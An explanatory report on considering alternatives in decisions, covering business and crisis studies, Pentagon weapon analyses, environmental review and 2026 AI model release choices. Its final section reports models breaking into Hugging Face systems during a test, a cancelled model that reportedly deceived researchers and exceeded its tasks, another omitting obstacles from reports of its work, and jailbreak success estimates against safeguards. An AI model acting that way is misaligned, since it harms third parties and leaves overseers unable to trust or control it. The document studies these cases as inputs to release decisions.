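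Eisenhardt's counts of alternatives include the status quo at two of the fast firms. Without it, two of the fast firms' five decisions had four alternatives and the other three had two, as did all five decisions at the slow firms. The firms differed more clearly in timing. The fast firms considered their alternatives simultaneously in all five decisions, while the slow firms did so in only two, both at the same company. Her evidence thus favours considering two alternatives together over considering them one after the other, but it is less informative about whether a longer list helps.

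Other differences between the firms could also explain the speed. The fast teams followed current sales and engineering figures closely, and their chief executives had experienced advisers. When a team couldn't agree, the chief executive decided, often with the executive whose department the choice most affected. Eisenhardt also drew her conclusions from the same eight firms she uses to illustrate them, so testing them would require other firms. She reports that fast decisions made in this way led to better performance, but eight firms are too few to rule out that better-run firms were simply faster.

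Executives at one fast firm, Promise, sometimes proposed options they did not support, to get more possibilities discussed and to test the group's thinking. These may be sham alternatives, but their use suggests that insincere options don't always get in the way. However, Eisenhardt doesn't show separately that the practice helped.

Her findings conflict with Klein's less than they appear to, because even a "fast" decision in her study took weeks or months. Triumph, one of the quickest firms, spent six weeks on each of its two decisions. A firm can investigate several alternatives in six weeks, but a commander under a collapsing roof doesn't have time to do that.

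### International crises

Governments in an international crisis often have only days to decide. Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth (1987) studied how American leaders handled 19 crises after the Second World War. They searched historical accounts for seven faults in the decision process, including a poor survey of the alternatives and a failure to reconsider options rejected earlier. Outside experts rated how each crisis affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises handled with fewer faults tended to have better outcomes.

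The correlation doesn't show how much the alternatives mattered, because the other faults included poor information and missing contingency plans. Hindsight may also have affected the historical accounts, as it may have the German managers' ratings.

In 1989 David Welch challenged the study's treatment of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He argued that newer evidence showed more faults in the American deliberations than Herek and his colleagues had found, even though the crisis ended well. They replied that his reassessment contained major errors. Specialists couldn't agree on how carefully President Kennedy's advisers had deliberated in one of the best-documented crises of the period, so the ratings of less well-known crises are probably uncertain too.

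Paul Anderson (1983) had studied the records of the same advisers' meetings and concluded that the advisers made a series of yes-or-no choices about separate proposals. They discussed several alternatives, including an air strike and a naval blockade, but mostly did not rank them against each other. A group can therefore consider many options and still decide yes or no on each one separately. Eisenhardt cites Anderson's article in support of comparing alternatives, but the process he describes is more like that of Klein's commanders, who accepted or rejected one action before turning to the next.

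### Options ready before the emergency

Familiarity explains much of the disagreement among these studies. Very strong chess players and commanders at ordinary fires could rely on a first idea because they had met similar situations many times. Weaker chess players' first moves were no better than their later ones, and the firefighters at the pumping station compared options much more often and eventually called in consultants. A board considering a new kind of technology is more like these last two groups, however long its members have been in business. If it has weeks to decide, Klein's findings give it little reason to consider only one alternative.

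People may also decide faster when they have prepared the options in advance. The commander at the highway sign could consider a harness, a strap and a belt in under a minute because the fire service had already bought them and trained its crews to use them. Zap could replace its preferred partner quickly because it was already talking to others. This explanation has less support than familiarity does, because none of these researchers compared groups that had prepared several options with groups that had not. If it is right, people could have several alternatives in an emergency without spending time searching for them.

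Suppose an engineer at the AI company discovers at two in the morning that criminals are using its released model to break into hospitals' computers. The status quo is to leave the model running, and the obvious alternative is to shut it down for everyone. If the company has already built and tested ways to switch off only the dangerous ability and to limit the model to vetted customers, the engineer has two more alternatives and can use either within minutes. If it hasn't, the engineer should probably shut the model down and let colleagues look for something better in the morning, since the hospitals remain exposed while the engineer searches. Requiring the engineer to find a second alternative before acting would prolong the attack, but the company could require one in its emergency plan months earlier.

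## Rules that require alternatives

A company that wrote a second alternative into its emergency plan would be following the example of governments. Since 1970, American law has required federal officials to consider alternatives before they approve projects such as dams and highways. Other rules now require the same for weapons, regulations and public investments. The US Department of Defense is the most useful case, because auditors have compared the alternatives its officials considered with how its weapon programmes turned out.

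### How the Pentagon compares weapons

Before a major weapon programme starts, the department requires an analysis of alternatives, a study that compares the effectiveness, costs and risks of several possible solutions. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) describes the process as it worked from 2003 to 2008. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

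The process begins when a sponsor, usually one of the armed services, reports something that American forces can't do and recommends one or more ways to fix it. If a joint military review confirms the need, an office under the Secretary of Defense tells a study team which questions to answer and which alternatives to include at a minimum. The team writes a study plan, which the office reviews. The team then estimates how well each alternative would work, what it would cost over its lifetime and what could go wrong. The office assesses the finished study, and senior officials choose an alternative. The study should also help the service set the weapon's detailed requirements, such as its speed and range. Officials should decide whether to start development only after these steps, at a review called Milestone B.

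A study takes from a few months to several years and costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, which is little compared with the programmes themselves. A programme counts as major if the department expects to spend more than $365 million on research and development, or $2.19 billion on procurement, in 2000 prices. In Weitzman's model, such a low search fee would justify a long search unless delay were very costly.

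### The record of 32 programmes

GAO reviewed 32 major programmes that started between 2003 and 2008, ten of which had no analysis of alternatives. The auditors called an analysis broad if it covered 8 to 26 alternatives within one concept, such as helicopters, or alternatives from more than one concept, such as ships and aircraft. A narrow analysis covered two to five alternatives within one concept. The auditors compared each programme with its original budget and schedule, and counted growth as high if development costs had risen by at least 25 percent or the weapon was more than 12 months late.

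| Analysis of alternatives | Programmes | Low growth | Moderate growth | High growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow | 13 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| None | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

High growth affected 11 percent of the programmes with a broad analysis and 62 percent of those with a narrow one. If breadth made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test, p = 0.03).

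That result depends on how GAO classified individual programmes. It put the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters, in the narrow group, although the programme's analysis also compared the ship with alternatives that weren't ships. That seems to meet the definition of broad. GAO may have discounted the comparison because the Navy had already settled on a ship. Moving this one programme to the broad group raises p to 0.10.

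Whether the status quo counts as an alternative also affects how an analysis is classified. The analysis for Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan for a new generation of networked vehicles and equipment, had seven options, too many for GAO's definition of narrow and too few for broad. Three of the seven were versions of the Army's existing forces, and GAO's "narrow" label fits only if those three are excluded, leaving four alternatives. The definitions are also an imperfect measure of variety, since a comparison of eight similar helicopters would count as broad.

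Programmes with no analysis did better than those with a narrow one, though the groups are so small that chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.21). A narrow analysis probably did no harm. Many of the ten programmes with no analysis were upgrades or new versions of existing systems, which are easier to forecast. One only changed the frequency of the B-2 bomber's radar. Another, the Standard Missile 6, was the next in a long series, and the Navy already had an analysis for the previous missile.

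According to GAO, skipping the analysis may have been appropriate in seven of the ten cases. Those seven are the ones with low growth, so hindsight may have influenced the judgement. The F-22 fighter modernisation was also an upgrade without its own analysis, but its growth was high, and GAO did not include it among the seven.

### Why the comparison doesn't prove cause

The department didn't choose at random which programmes would get a broad analysis. The narrow group contained some of the most ambitious projects, including Future Combat Systems, a new class of destroyer and a new aircraft carrier. Several programmes in the broad group adapted existing products. The EA-18G was a version of the F/A-18 fighter, the P-8A patrol aircraft was based on Boeing's 737 airliner, and the Light Utility Helicopter was a commercial model. These programmes were less likely to go over budget regardless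 of which alternatives the department had considered.

Good practices also occurred together, as they did in Nutt's cases. Eight of the nine broad analyses adequately assessed the risks of every alternative, but only two of the 13 narrow ones did. The figures therefore can't separate the benefit of having more alternatives from the benefit of asking what could go wrong with each.

The timing of the analysis distinguishes the troubled programmes at least as well as its breadth does. GAO lists how long before the start of development each analysis ended, except for one it couldn't date. Four analyses ended less than a year before development started and one ended after it started. All five of those programmes had high growth, compared with four of the 16 whose analyses ended at least a year before (p = 0.006).

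All five late analyses were narrow. Among programmes with earlier analyses, high growth affected 1 of 9 with a broad analysis and 3 of 7 with a narrow one, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.26). The one-year cut-off comes from inspecting the data, which makes the effect of timing look stronger than it is. A late analysis may also be a sign that the whole programme was rushed. Still, some of the apparent advantage of broad analyses may have come from finishing early enough for officials to use them. Broad analyses took only slightly longer, with a median of 17 months compared with 15 for narrow ones.

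Cost growth is also a limited measure of a decision, because it compares a programme only with its own original forecast. A weapon can arrive on time and on budget and still be the wrong one to buy. If analysts only added options and picked the one that looked best, the optimizer's curse would make results fall further short of the estimates. So if broad analyses did reduce cost growth, they probably did so by improving the estimates.

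The auditors also took their measurements early, when some programmes had been in development for only a year or so. The CH-53K heavy-lift helicopter and JLENS, a system of tethered radar balloons, were both in the broad group and had low growth in 2009. The helicopter was due to enter service in 2015 but didn't do so until 2022. One of the JLENS balloons broke loose in 2015, and the programme soon lost its funding. Programmes in the narrow group may have deteriorated as well, so later figures wouldn't necessarily reverse the comparison. The review also excludes programmes that the department had terminated before 2008, which probably include some of the worst.

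### Choosing first and comparing afterwards

Several officials told GAO that an analysis of alternatives had often simply validated a concept the sponsor had already selected. The Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, intended to replace its ageing Kiowa scout helicopters, is a clear example. In its first proposal, the Army mentioned drones, more attack helicopters and other reconnaissance equipment, but concluded that a modified version of an existing scout helicopter would be best. The Army wanted a replacement soon, special forces already flew a similar model, and it had to quickly spend money left over from a cancelled helicopter programme.

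The analysis that followed compared an improved Kiowa with four helicopters already on the market. A single discovery, such as that enemy forces could easily shoot down small helicopters, would have counted against all five. The Army also required that two of the helicopters fit inside a C-130 transport plane and be ready to fight within 15 minutes of landing, which excluded helicopters with two engines. The Center for Naval Analyses, a research centre that later studied the programme for the Army, couldn't tell whether the mission needed these conditions.

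Within three years, research and development costs rose from about $360 million to $940 million. The department cancelled the programme in 2008 after finding that at least one alternative could do the job as well or better for less money. The Army therefore had a live alternative that it had either missed or rejected in its analysis.

Requirements can also keep rivals out of the same study. Two Air Force commands wanted to be able to strike distant targets quickly. The one responsible for bombers defined the need as hitting a target within a day. The one responsible for missiles defined it as hitting a target within a certain number of hours, which only a missile could do. The Secretary of Defense's office tried to get both weapons into one analysis, but the commands argued that their requirements were too different, and each started its own. Either study could have compared a dozen designs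 without including the most obvious competitor, the other command's weapon.

In other cases, the comparison came too late to change the decision. The analysis for Future Combat Systems ended in the month development began, a month after the Army's requirements had won approval. The analysis for WIN-T, an Army communications network, ended about 16 months after the programme started. With the Littoral Combat Ship, the Navy set up a programme office and asked companies for designs before its analysts had finished. Their rough cost estimates were far above the Navy's target of $220 million, but the Navy didn't use them to make cost decisions. Development costs later rose by 151 percent, and the ship's cost ended up closer to the analysts' estimates than to the target.

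### The implicit favourite

People also choose first and compare afterwards when no rule requires them to compare anything. In the 1960s, Peer Soelberg of MIT followed business students he had taught to compare options systematically as they looked for jobs. He found that they often had a favourite, which he called the implicit favourite, before they would admit to having decided. They kept a second offer mainly as a "confirmation candidate" for the favourite to beat, and compared the two until they found criteria and weights that put the favourite ahead. In his book *Sources of Power* (1998), Gary Klein recounts that Soelberg could predict the students' choices with 87 percent accuracy up to three weeks before they announced them.

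His model has had only limited support since. Power and Aldag reviewed the evidence in 1985 and found few good tests, with mixed results. If a person's first choice is usually the best, as it was for the handball players, an honest comparison will usually confirm it, so successful predictions don't prove that the comparison was a sham.

An implicit favourite is harder for an organisation to give up than for a student, who loses only some pride by changing his mind. A weapon programme, for example, may already have an office, a budget and staff whose careers depend on it. Nutt's managers who imposed a solution did not compare it with anything. A rule that requires a comparison may change how such managers document a decision without changing how they make it.

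A comparison that confirms the favourite can still be useful. When the Navy wanted to replace an old patrol aircraft, guidance from the Secretary of Defense's office led the analysts to also consider submarines, helicopters and drones. According to GAO, they concluded that a crewed aircraft was still the best choice, and this became the P-8A. But they also found that drones could take over some of the patrols, and the Navy later started a separate drone programme.

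### Reforms and their results

The Defense Department changed its rules in 2008 and 2009, partly on instructions from Congress. Analyses had to start earlier, the Secretary of Defense's office had to approve each study plan instead of only reviewing it, and sponsors could recommend only a broad type of solution. GAO thought these changes promising but asked for specific standards on how to do an analysis.

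GAO later wrote such standards itself. Its *DOE and NNSA Project Management* (2014), a review of the Department of Energy and its nuclear weapons agency, drew 24 best practices from guidance used by seven organisations. GAO's *Best Practices for the Analysis of Alternatives Process* reduced the list to 22. The Department of Energy adopted them in its own guide, according to H2C's *Analysis of Alternatives*. The Pentagon was slower to follow them. GAO's *Joint Intelligence Analysis Complex* (2016) found that the Pentagon had only partially followed the practices when it decided to move an intelligence centre to a Royal Air Force base in England.

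*Assessment of Analysis of Alternative Studies in the Department of Defense* (Joseph, 2021), a later review from inside the Pentagon, found that many of the old problems remained. It reports the findings of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the government. Only half of the analyses the institute examined considered a reasonable set of alternatives. In the others, analysts declared certain options the best candidates without a rigorous comparison. Only about half of all the studies supported their recommendations with analysis. Some analysts rejected feasible alternatives for missing a single requirement, while others recommended a solution that missed some requirements. Some also left out the status quo, which the department's instructions have explicitly required analyses to include since August 2020.

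Joseph also surveyed the people who had done the analyses. Respondents reported at least some bias towards a particular solution in five of the seven analyses. The survey is weak evidence because only four people replied, and one of them answered for three of the analyses. However, they had more reason to hide this bias than to exaggerate it.

Congress had limited each analysis to nine months, although the 25 major analyses between 2015 and 2020 took a median of 13 months. The Institute for Defense Analyses recommended allowing at least 12, and more for contentious purchases. A deadline may stop a sponsor's rivals from using the study to delay a programme, but it also favours the sponsor, who usually starts with the most information about one option.

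The Pentagon wants to "significantly reduce" its use of analyses of alternatives, according to Defense Daily's *DoD’s Acquisition Overhaul Aims To Reform Bid Protests, Analysis Of Alternatives Studies*. The *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, issued in November 2025 under the department's new name, the Department of War, calls these studies redundant and excessive and proposes to assess commercial products, existing technologies and competing prototypes instead. The directive behind the strategy gave officials 150 days to revise their guidance so that prototypes would replace analyses "where possible", according to the legal briefing *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*. Congress may not agree that the studies are redundant, since the House defence bill for 2027, in the copy on Bill Sponsor, has a section on an analysis of alternatives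 for new transport aircraft.

Nelson's work on parallel development gives the Pentagon a good argument, and several competing prototypes are likely to be live alternatives. But a competition between prototypes starts after someone has decided what kind of weapon to build. The Army used a similar argument to avoid an analysis for its Sky Warrior drone, saying that the contest between bidders would compare alternatives adequately. GAO thought the Army had missed a chance to learn about the other services' drones and to save money by sharing designs. The Air Force's Predator could already do some of what the Army wanted. Sky Warrior's total cost rose by 138 percent, and the programme fell 47 months behind schedule.

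Prototyping is also no guarantee of speed. In the defence authorisation act for the 2016 fiscal year, Congress created a fast-track route for weapons that the forces could prototype or field within five years. Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports GAO's finding that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. A GAO director said that this was why weapons weren't arriving any faster. (The headline misstates the delay: twelve years is the average time a major programme takes to deliver a weapon, not how late it is.)

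The incentive to choose early would also remain after the change. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster Before the Next War Arrives?*, explains that the department has to secure money for a programme years ahead, before fully understanding the case for it. Officials then award large contracts quickly so that another programme can't take the money. In its annual assessment for 2026, GAO added that the department had struggled to carry out earlier reforms that were also meant to deliver weapons faster.

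### Environmental review

The oldest of these American rules comes from the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must publish a detailed statement of the effects and the alternatives. In its 1978 regulations, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality called the comparison of alternatives "the heart" of the statement. It required agencies to explore all reasonable alternatives, give substantial treatment to each, include the option of no action, and briefly explain why they had eliminated others.

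The law doesn't require an agency to choose the least harmful alternative. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the law forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. An agency can comply by describing a better alternative fairly and then rejecting it.

Agencies can also limit the comparison through how they define a project's purpose, much as the Army did with its helicopter. In a 1991 case, a cargo airline wanted to base its operations at the airport in Toledo, Ohio. The Federal Aviation Administration examined only two options in detail: approving the airport's expansion or doing nothing. A federal appeals court accepted this whether-or-not decision under the rule requiring alternatives, because the agency had reasonably defined the purpose as helping to launch the new cargo hub in Toledo.

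Another appeals court was stricter in 1997. The Army Corps of Engineers had assumed that a single new reservoir must supply both the town of Marion, Illinois, and a neighbouring water district. The court found that the Corps should have considered a separate source for each. So whether a court found the alternatives adequate depended partly on how willing its judges were to question the sponsor's description of the problem.

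Congress rewrote the duty in 2023. Agencies must now consider a "reasonable range" of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose and need of the proposal. This excludes sham alternatives that nobody could carry out, but it also makes the definition of the purpose more important. The same amendments let the company that wants a project prepare its own environmental statement under the agency's supervision, and generally limit statements to 150 pages and two years' work.

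Two changes in 2025 weakened outside control further. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations, effective in April, which left the law in place but let each agency write its own procedures. In May, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute over an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil from Utah. The case concerned the effects of extra drilling and refining, not alternatives to the railway. But the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how broadly and deeply they study a project, including how they assess feasible alternatives. Courts may now be less willing to question an agency as the judges did in the Marion case.

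Some evidence suggests that environmental review changes projects. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, compared companies' original proposals for oil and gas projects in the western United States with the versions that agencies approved, and found that the approved versions had smaller expected environmental effects. This evidence is more direct than GAO's because it compares each project with its own earlier version. But a company that expects to bargain may start by asking for more than it needs. The study also can't separate the effect of comparing alternatives from the effects of public comments, negotiation and the threat of a lawsuit. Steinemann (2001), in *Improving Alternatives for Environmental Impact Assessment*, however, found that the alternatives often reflected narrow project objectives and the preferences of the people deciding.

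### Long lists and short lists

Officials who follow the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, compare options twice. They first draw up a long list by varying what a project would cover, how it would work, who would deliver it, when, and how the government would pay. They test these options against the project's aims and a set of success factors, then study only a short list of the best in detail. The short list normally contains business as usual, a "do minimum" option that just meets the core requirements, a preferred way forward, and an option that is either more or less ambitious than the preferred one. If business as usual is the status quo, the short list has at least three alternatives to it.

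A long list lets officials consider unusual ideas before anyone pays for a full study. But officials identify the preferred way forward before the detailed comparison, and may design the other options as variations on it. A department that prefers a new railway could end up comparing it with a shorter railway and a faster railway. The long list helps only if it includes better buses and officials remove them only for good reasons.

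American regulators have a similar duty when they write major rules. White House guidance suggests, for example, that they consider giving the public information instead of regulating, or setting different requirements for large and small firms. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours market solutions, reports in *Regulatory Alternatives* that agencies thoroughly assess a wide variety of alternatives for only a handful of major regulations.

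### What keeps alternatives live

A rule can control the date of the comparison more easily than anything else about it. In 2009 GAO recommended that analyses end before a service's requirements become final, because those requirements may rule out all but one solution. One participant in Joseph's survey went further and advised against funding any programme before its analysis had started. But an early comparison has to rely on rough estimates, so officials may need to repeat it once they know more. Analysts can also do a good comparison without early timing. For the CH-53K and the Light Utility Helicopter, they made a broad comparison and paid adequate attention to risk, even though both programmes had an early favourite and a rushed or badly timed analysis.

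It also matters who can add an option. A sponsor who writes the whole list can choose rivals that will lose. The Navy learned how useful patrol drones could be because an outside office had insisted on a wider study. In the dispute over bombers and missiles, the same office asked for a wider study but couldn't get one. An outsider therefore needs the power to add an alternative, and should preferably have different goals from the sponsor.

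Analysts then have to examine the alternatives in similar depth. For Future Combat Systems, they assessed the technical risks of the new designs but didn't compare them with the risks of improving existing vehicles, so the new designs looked more effective but no more likely to fail. GAO's *Phase: Analyze alternatives* calls for analyzing the risks of each alternative separately and testing how its costs and benefits would change if the main assumptions were wrong.

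Studying every alternative in equal depth would be too expensive, so analysts have to drop some early. The analysts for a new presidential helicopter eliminated 19 alternatives early and studied three. Early elimination gives a sponsor another chance to remove a serious rival to its preferred option. GAO's *Phase: Document and review the AOA process* calls for written reasons why each alternative is or isn't viable. These make it easier for others to notice when a sponsor eliminates a good option, but they don't prevent it.

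That person should be independent of the sponsor. GAO's *Appendix XI* separates the analysis team from the decision-maker, and suggests that independent experts keep the decision-maker informed. GAO's *AOA Process Reliability Assessment* also covers whether the process was predisposed towards one alternative. But a reviewer who arrives late can't do much. The guidance for the Littoral Combat Ship came about a year after its analysis had begun. Approval of the study plan isn't enough by itself either, since the Pentagon introduced it in 2008 and still had the problems Joseph describes.

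A reviewer could also count how often the sponsor's favourite loses. Sponsors tend to put forward their best idea, so the favourite should usually win, but not always. If the rivals deserved to win even 15 percent of the time, the favourite would win 20 comparisons in a row only about 4 percent of the time. A longer run of wins would suggest that the rivals are shams. GAO asked programme officials how the analysis had changed their original concept, but didn't report in its review how often the concept had changed.

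## Decisions to release or restrict an AI model

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, as the AI company in our example does. Both released their models to the public with most of that ability blocked, and gave vetted security teams fuller access. Developers rarely released models this way a few years earlier.

### From GPT-2 to a scale of release methods

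In 2019, AI researchers usually either published a finished model or withheld it. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue almost any text in fluent English. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It published versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse and let some outside researchers study the larger versions. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

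GPT-2 became the standard example of a staged release. OpenAI could have stopped after any step, but it couldn't go back, because people kept the versions they had downloaded. Waiting also became less useful as others caught up. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By November, the public would have had access to such a model even if OpenAI had kept the original private.

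Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, later arranged the possible methods on a scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) has six levels:

- fully closed, where only the developer can use the model;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access, through the developer's own website or app;
- cloud or API access, where customers' programs send requests to the model;
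- downloadable access, where people can run the model on their own computers;
- fully open, where the developer also publishes the training data and code.

Further down the list, outsiders can examine the model more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over what they do with it. A company asking "Do we release it or not?" could use the scale to find several alternatives. Staged release doesn't fit the scale well because it describes how access changes over time, not a level of access. The scale also ranks access to a model as a whole, whereas by 2026 developers were giving different customers different abilities from the same model.

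### GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra performed so well in the company's tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

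Before OpenAI was certain whether Astra met the threshold, it paused internal work on the model that didn't comply with stricter security rules and began testing its safeguards more heavily. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold, and it released Astra two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to Daybreak Blue, a larger tier of approved defenders.

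OpenAI therefore combined several of the options on our imaginary company's list. It delayed the release, blocked the dangerous ability for most users and gave fuller access only to a few vetted users. Such combinations make the options harder to count, because a company that can choose each of these three measures separately has eight possible packages. The delay also differed from the one on our list, because the August announcement described how OpenAI would improve its safeguards but set no test that they had to pass.

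Keeping the model inside the company also carried risk. OpenAI planned for the possibility that a criminal might misuse Astra and the possibility that the model might attack something without anyone asking it to. The second could happen during internal work. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's rules therefore required safeguards for internal use as well. Keeping a model internal can carry serious risks, which managers need to estimate as they would for any alternative.

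OpenAI's final choice was a whether-or-not decision about one package, although other packages were possible. Its staff prepared an internal Safeguards Report, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leaders determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. As with Denver's airport, a series of earlier choices may have led up to this decision, and OpenAI could have compared real alternatives when it decided which functions to block and for whom.

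OpenAI compared how well two levels of access served defenders. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a flaw. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92 percent. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the share rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. These figures show how much defenders lose under the standard limits. To choose between the two levels, managers would also need to know how much damage attackers could do if everyone had Daybreak Blue, which the comparison didn't measure.

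Blocking an ability is a live alternative only if the block holds. OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, and the model refused 91.5 percent of them without help from any other safeguard. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. If each prompt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried eight would have about an even chance of getting through. Real attackers also face filters that check their conversations, and OpenAI can suspend their accounts. Four outside firms tested Astra's safeguards and found no way around them that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own automated search found new tricks that got help with writing exploits, and the company added defences against them.

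The staged rollout also annoyed customers. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman apologised and promised broader access soon. Such promises can make it harder to stop a rollout between stages.

OpenAI has since tightened the limits. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better at exploiting flaws than GPT-6 Astra. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, the new model ran arbitrary code in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for the earlier one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It also refuses more cyber requests by default, which OpenAI admits makes it less useful for legitimate security work. OpenAI planned to offer reduced refusals at launch only to a smaller group with separate approval for Daybreak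 Red, according to a plan quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. When OpenAI introduced the two tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, it had reserved Red for models trained specially for cybersecurity.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* presents the same release as a loosening, reporting that OpenAI began selling to the public the kind of cyber ability it had limited to vetted teams two weeks earlier. The two accounts are compatible, because everyone can buy the model that has this ability, but the limits determine how much of it most customers can use. Public safety therefore depends more on the limits than it would if only vetted teams had the model. In early tests, the GPT-6.2 models were less resistant than GPT-6 Astra to attempts to bypass their rules, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals in response.

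### One Anthropic model in two forms

Anthropic's options grew from one release to the next. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos only to selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. In June it released a newer model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

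Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passed some potentially dangerous requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that couldn't reason well enough to complete them. Users who were wrongly suspected still got an answer, so this inconvenienced honest customers less than a refusal would have. But the system could only redirect requests it recognised as dangerous, so an attacker who disguised a request well enough would still reach the stronger model.

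Anthropic's releases show how a new alternative can change a decision. In April, it offered its new model only to selected partners. Two months later, it could offer a model of the same class to the public because it had a way to separate dangerous requests from the rest. The public release benefited millions of ordinary users, but it also gave attackers a system to probe, which the partner-only release had not. Whether the second decision was better than the first depends mostly on how many dangerous requests the system misses.

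On 1 September, Anthropic used the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted access programmes, and its safeguards are designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable 5.2 was available by November.

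By September, Anthropic was familiar with releasing one model in two forms. A partner-only release was presumably still feasible, since the company had done one in April. Repeating a method that has worked saves time, as it did for Klein's fire commanders, but Anthropic gets slower and less reliable feedback than they did.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model hadn't followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying that the model wasn't as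 good as the company wanted at staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done.

Restricting access, as OpenAI had done with Astra's cyber functions, would have done little about these faults. Vetting users can keep criminals out, but a model that exceeds its instructions could still delete a trustworthy hospital's files. Other intermediate alternatives might have helped more, such as releasing a version that only answered questions and couldn't operate other software, or one that asked for permission before every action. Bloomberg doesn't mention either, and OpenAI may have considered them and found them too limited to be worth selling.

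OpenAI also had a good status quo, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. By cancelling the update, the company gave up an improvement but still had a product to sell. As in the theoretical examples, a good status quo makes any new alternative less valuable. The decision is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if it had to hold back its only competitive model. It does show that not releasing a model was a live option at the company that month, which outsiders can't learn from a successful launch.

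Later events make the cancellation look more like a delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the cancellation, and on 26 October it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it had met when describing its work, which resembles one of the faults OpenAI had found in GPT-6.1 Astra. This comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

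### What the developers disclosed

| Decision | Options named | Who proposed them | What the developer analysed | Rejected options disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Delay for stronger safeguards; general release with limits; fuller cyber access for testers, then Daybreak Blue | Unclear; an advisory group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders decided | Safeguards, and usefulness to defenders with standard and Daybreak Blue access | None in *Path to Astra* |
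| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | General release with more safeguards; trusted access with fewer | Unclear | Unclear whether Anthropic compared the two-form release with another plan | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October release; holding the model back | Unclear | The model's behaviour in internal tests | The October release; Bloomberg mentions no partial release |

*Path to Astra* explains why OpenAI trusts its safeguards, but doesn't name any option that the company turned down. OpenAI may have carefully considered giving the whole model only to vetted users, as Anthropic had done in April, or holding Astra back for another three months, but readers can't tell whether it did or why it decided against either option.

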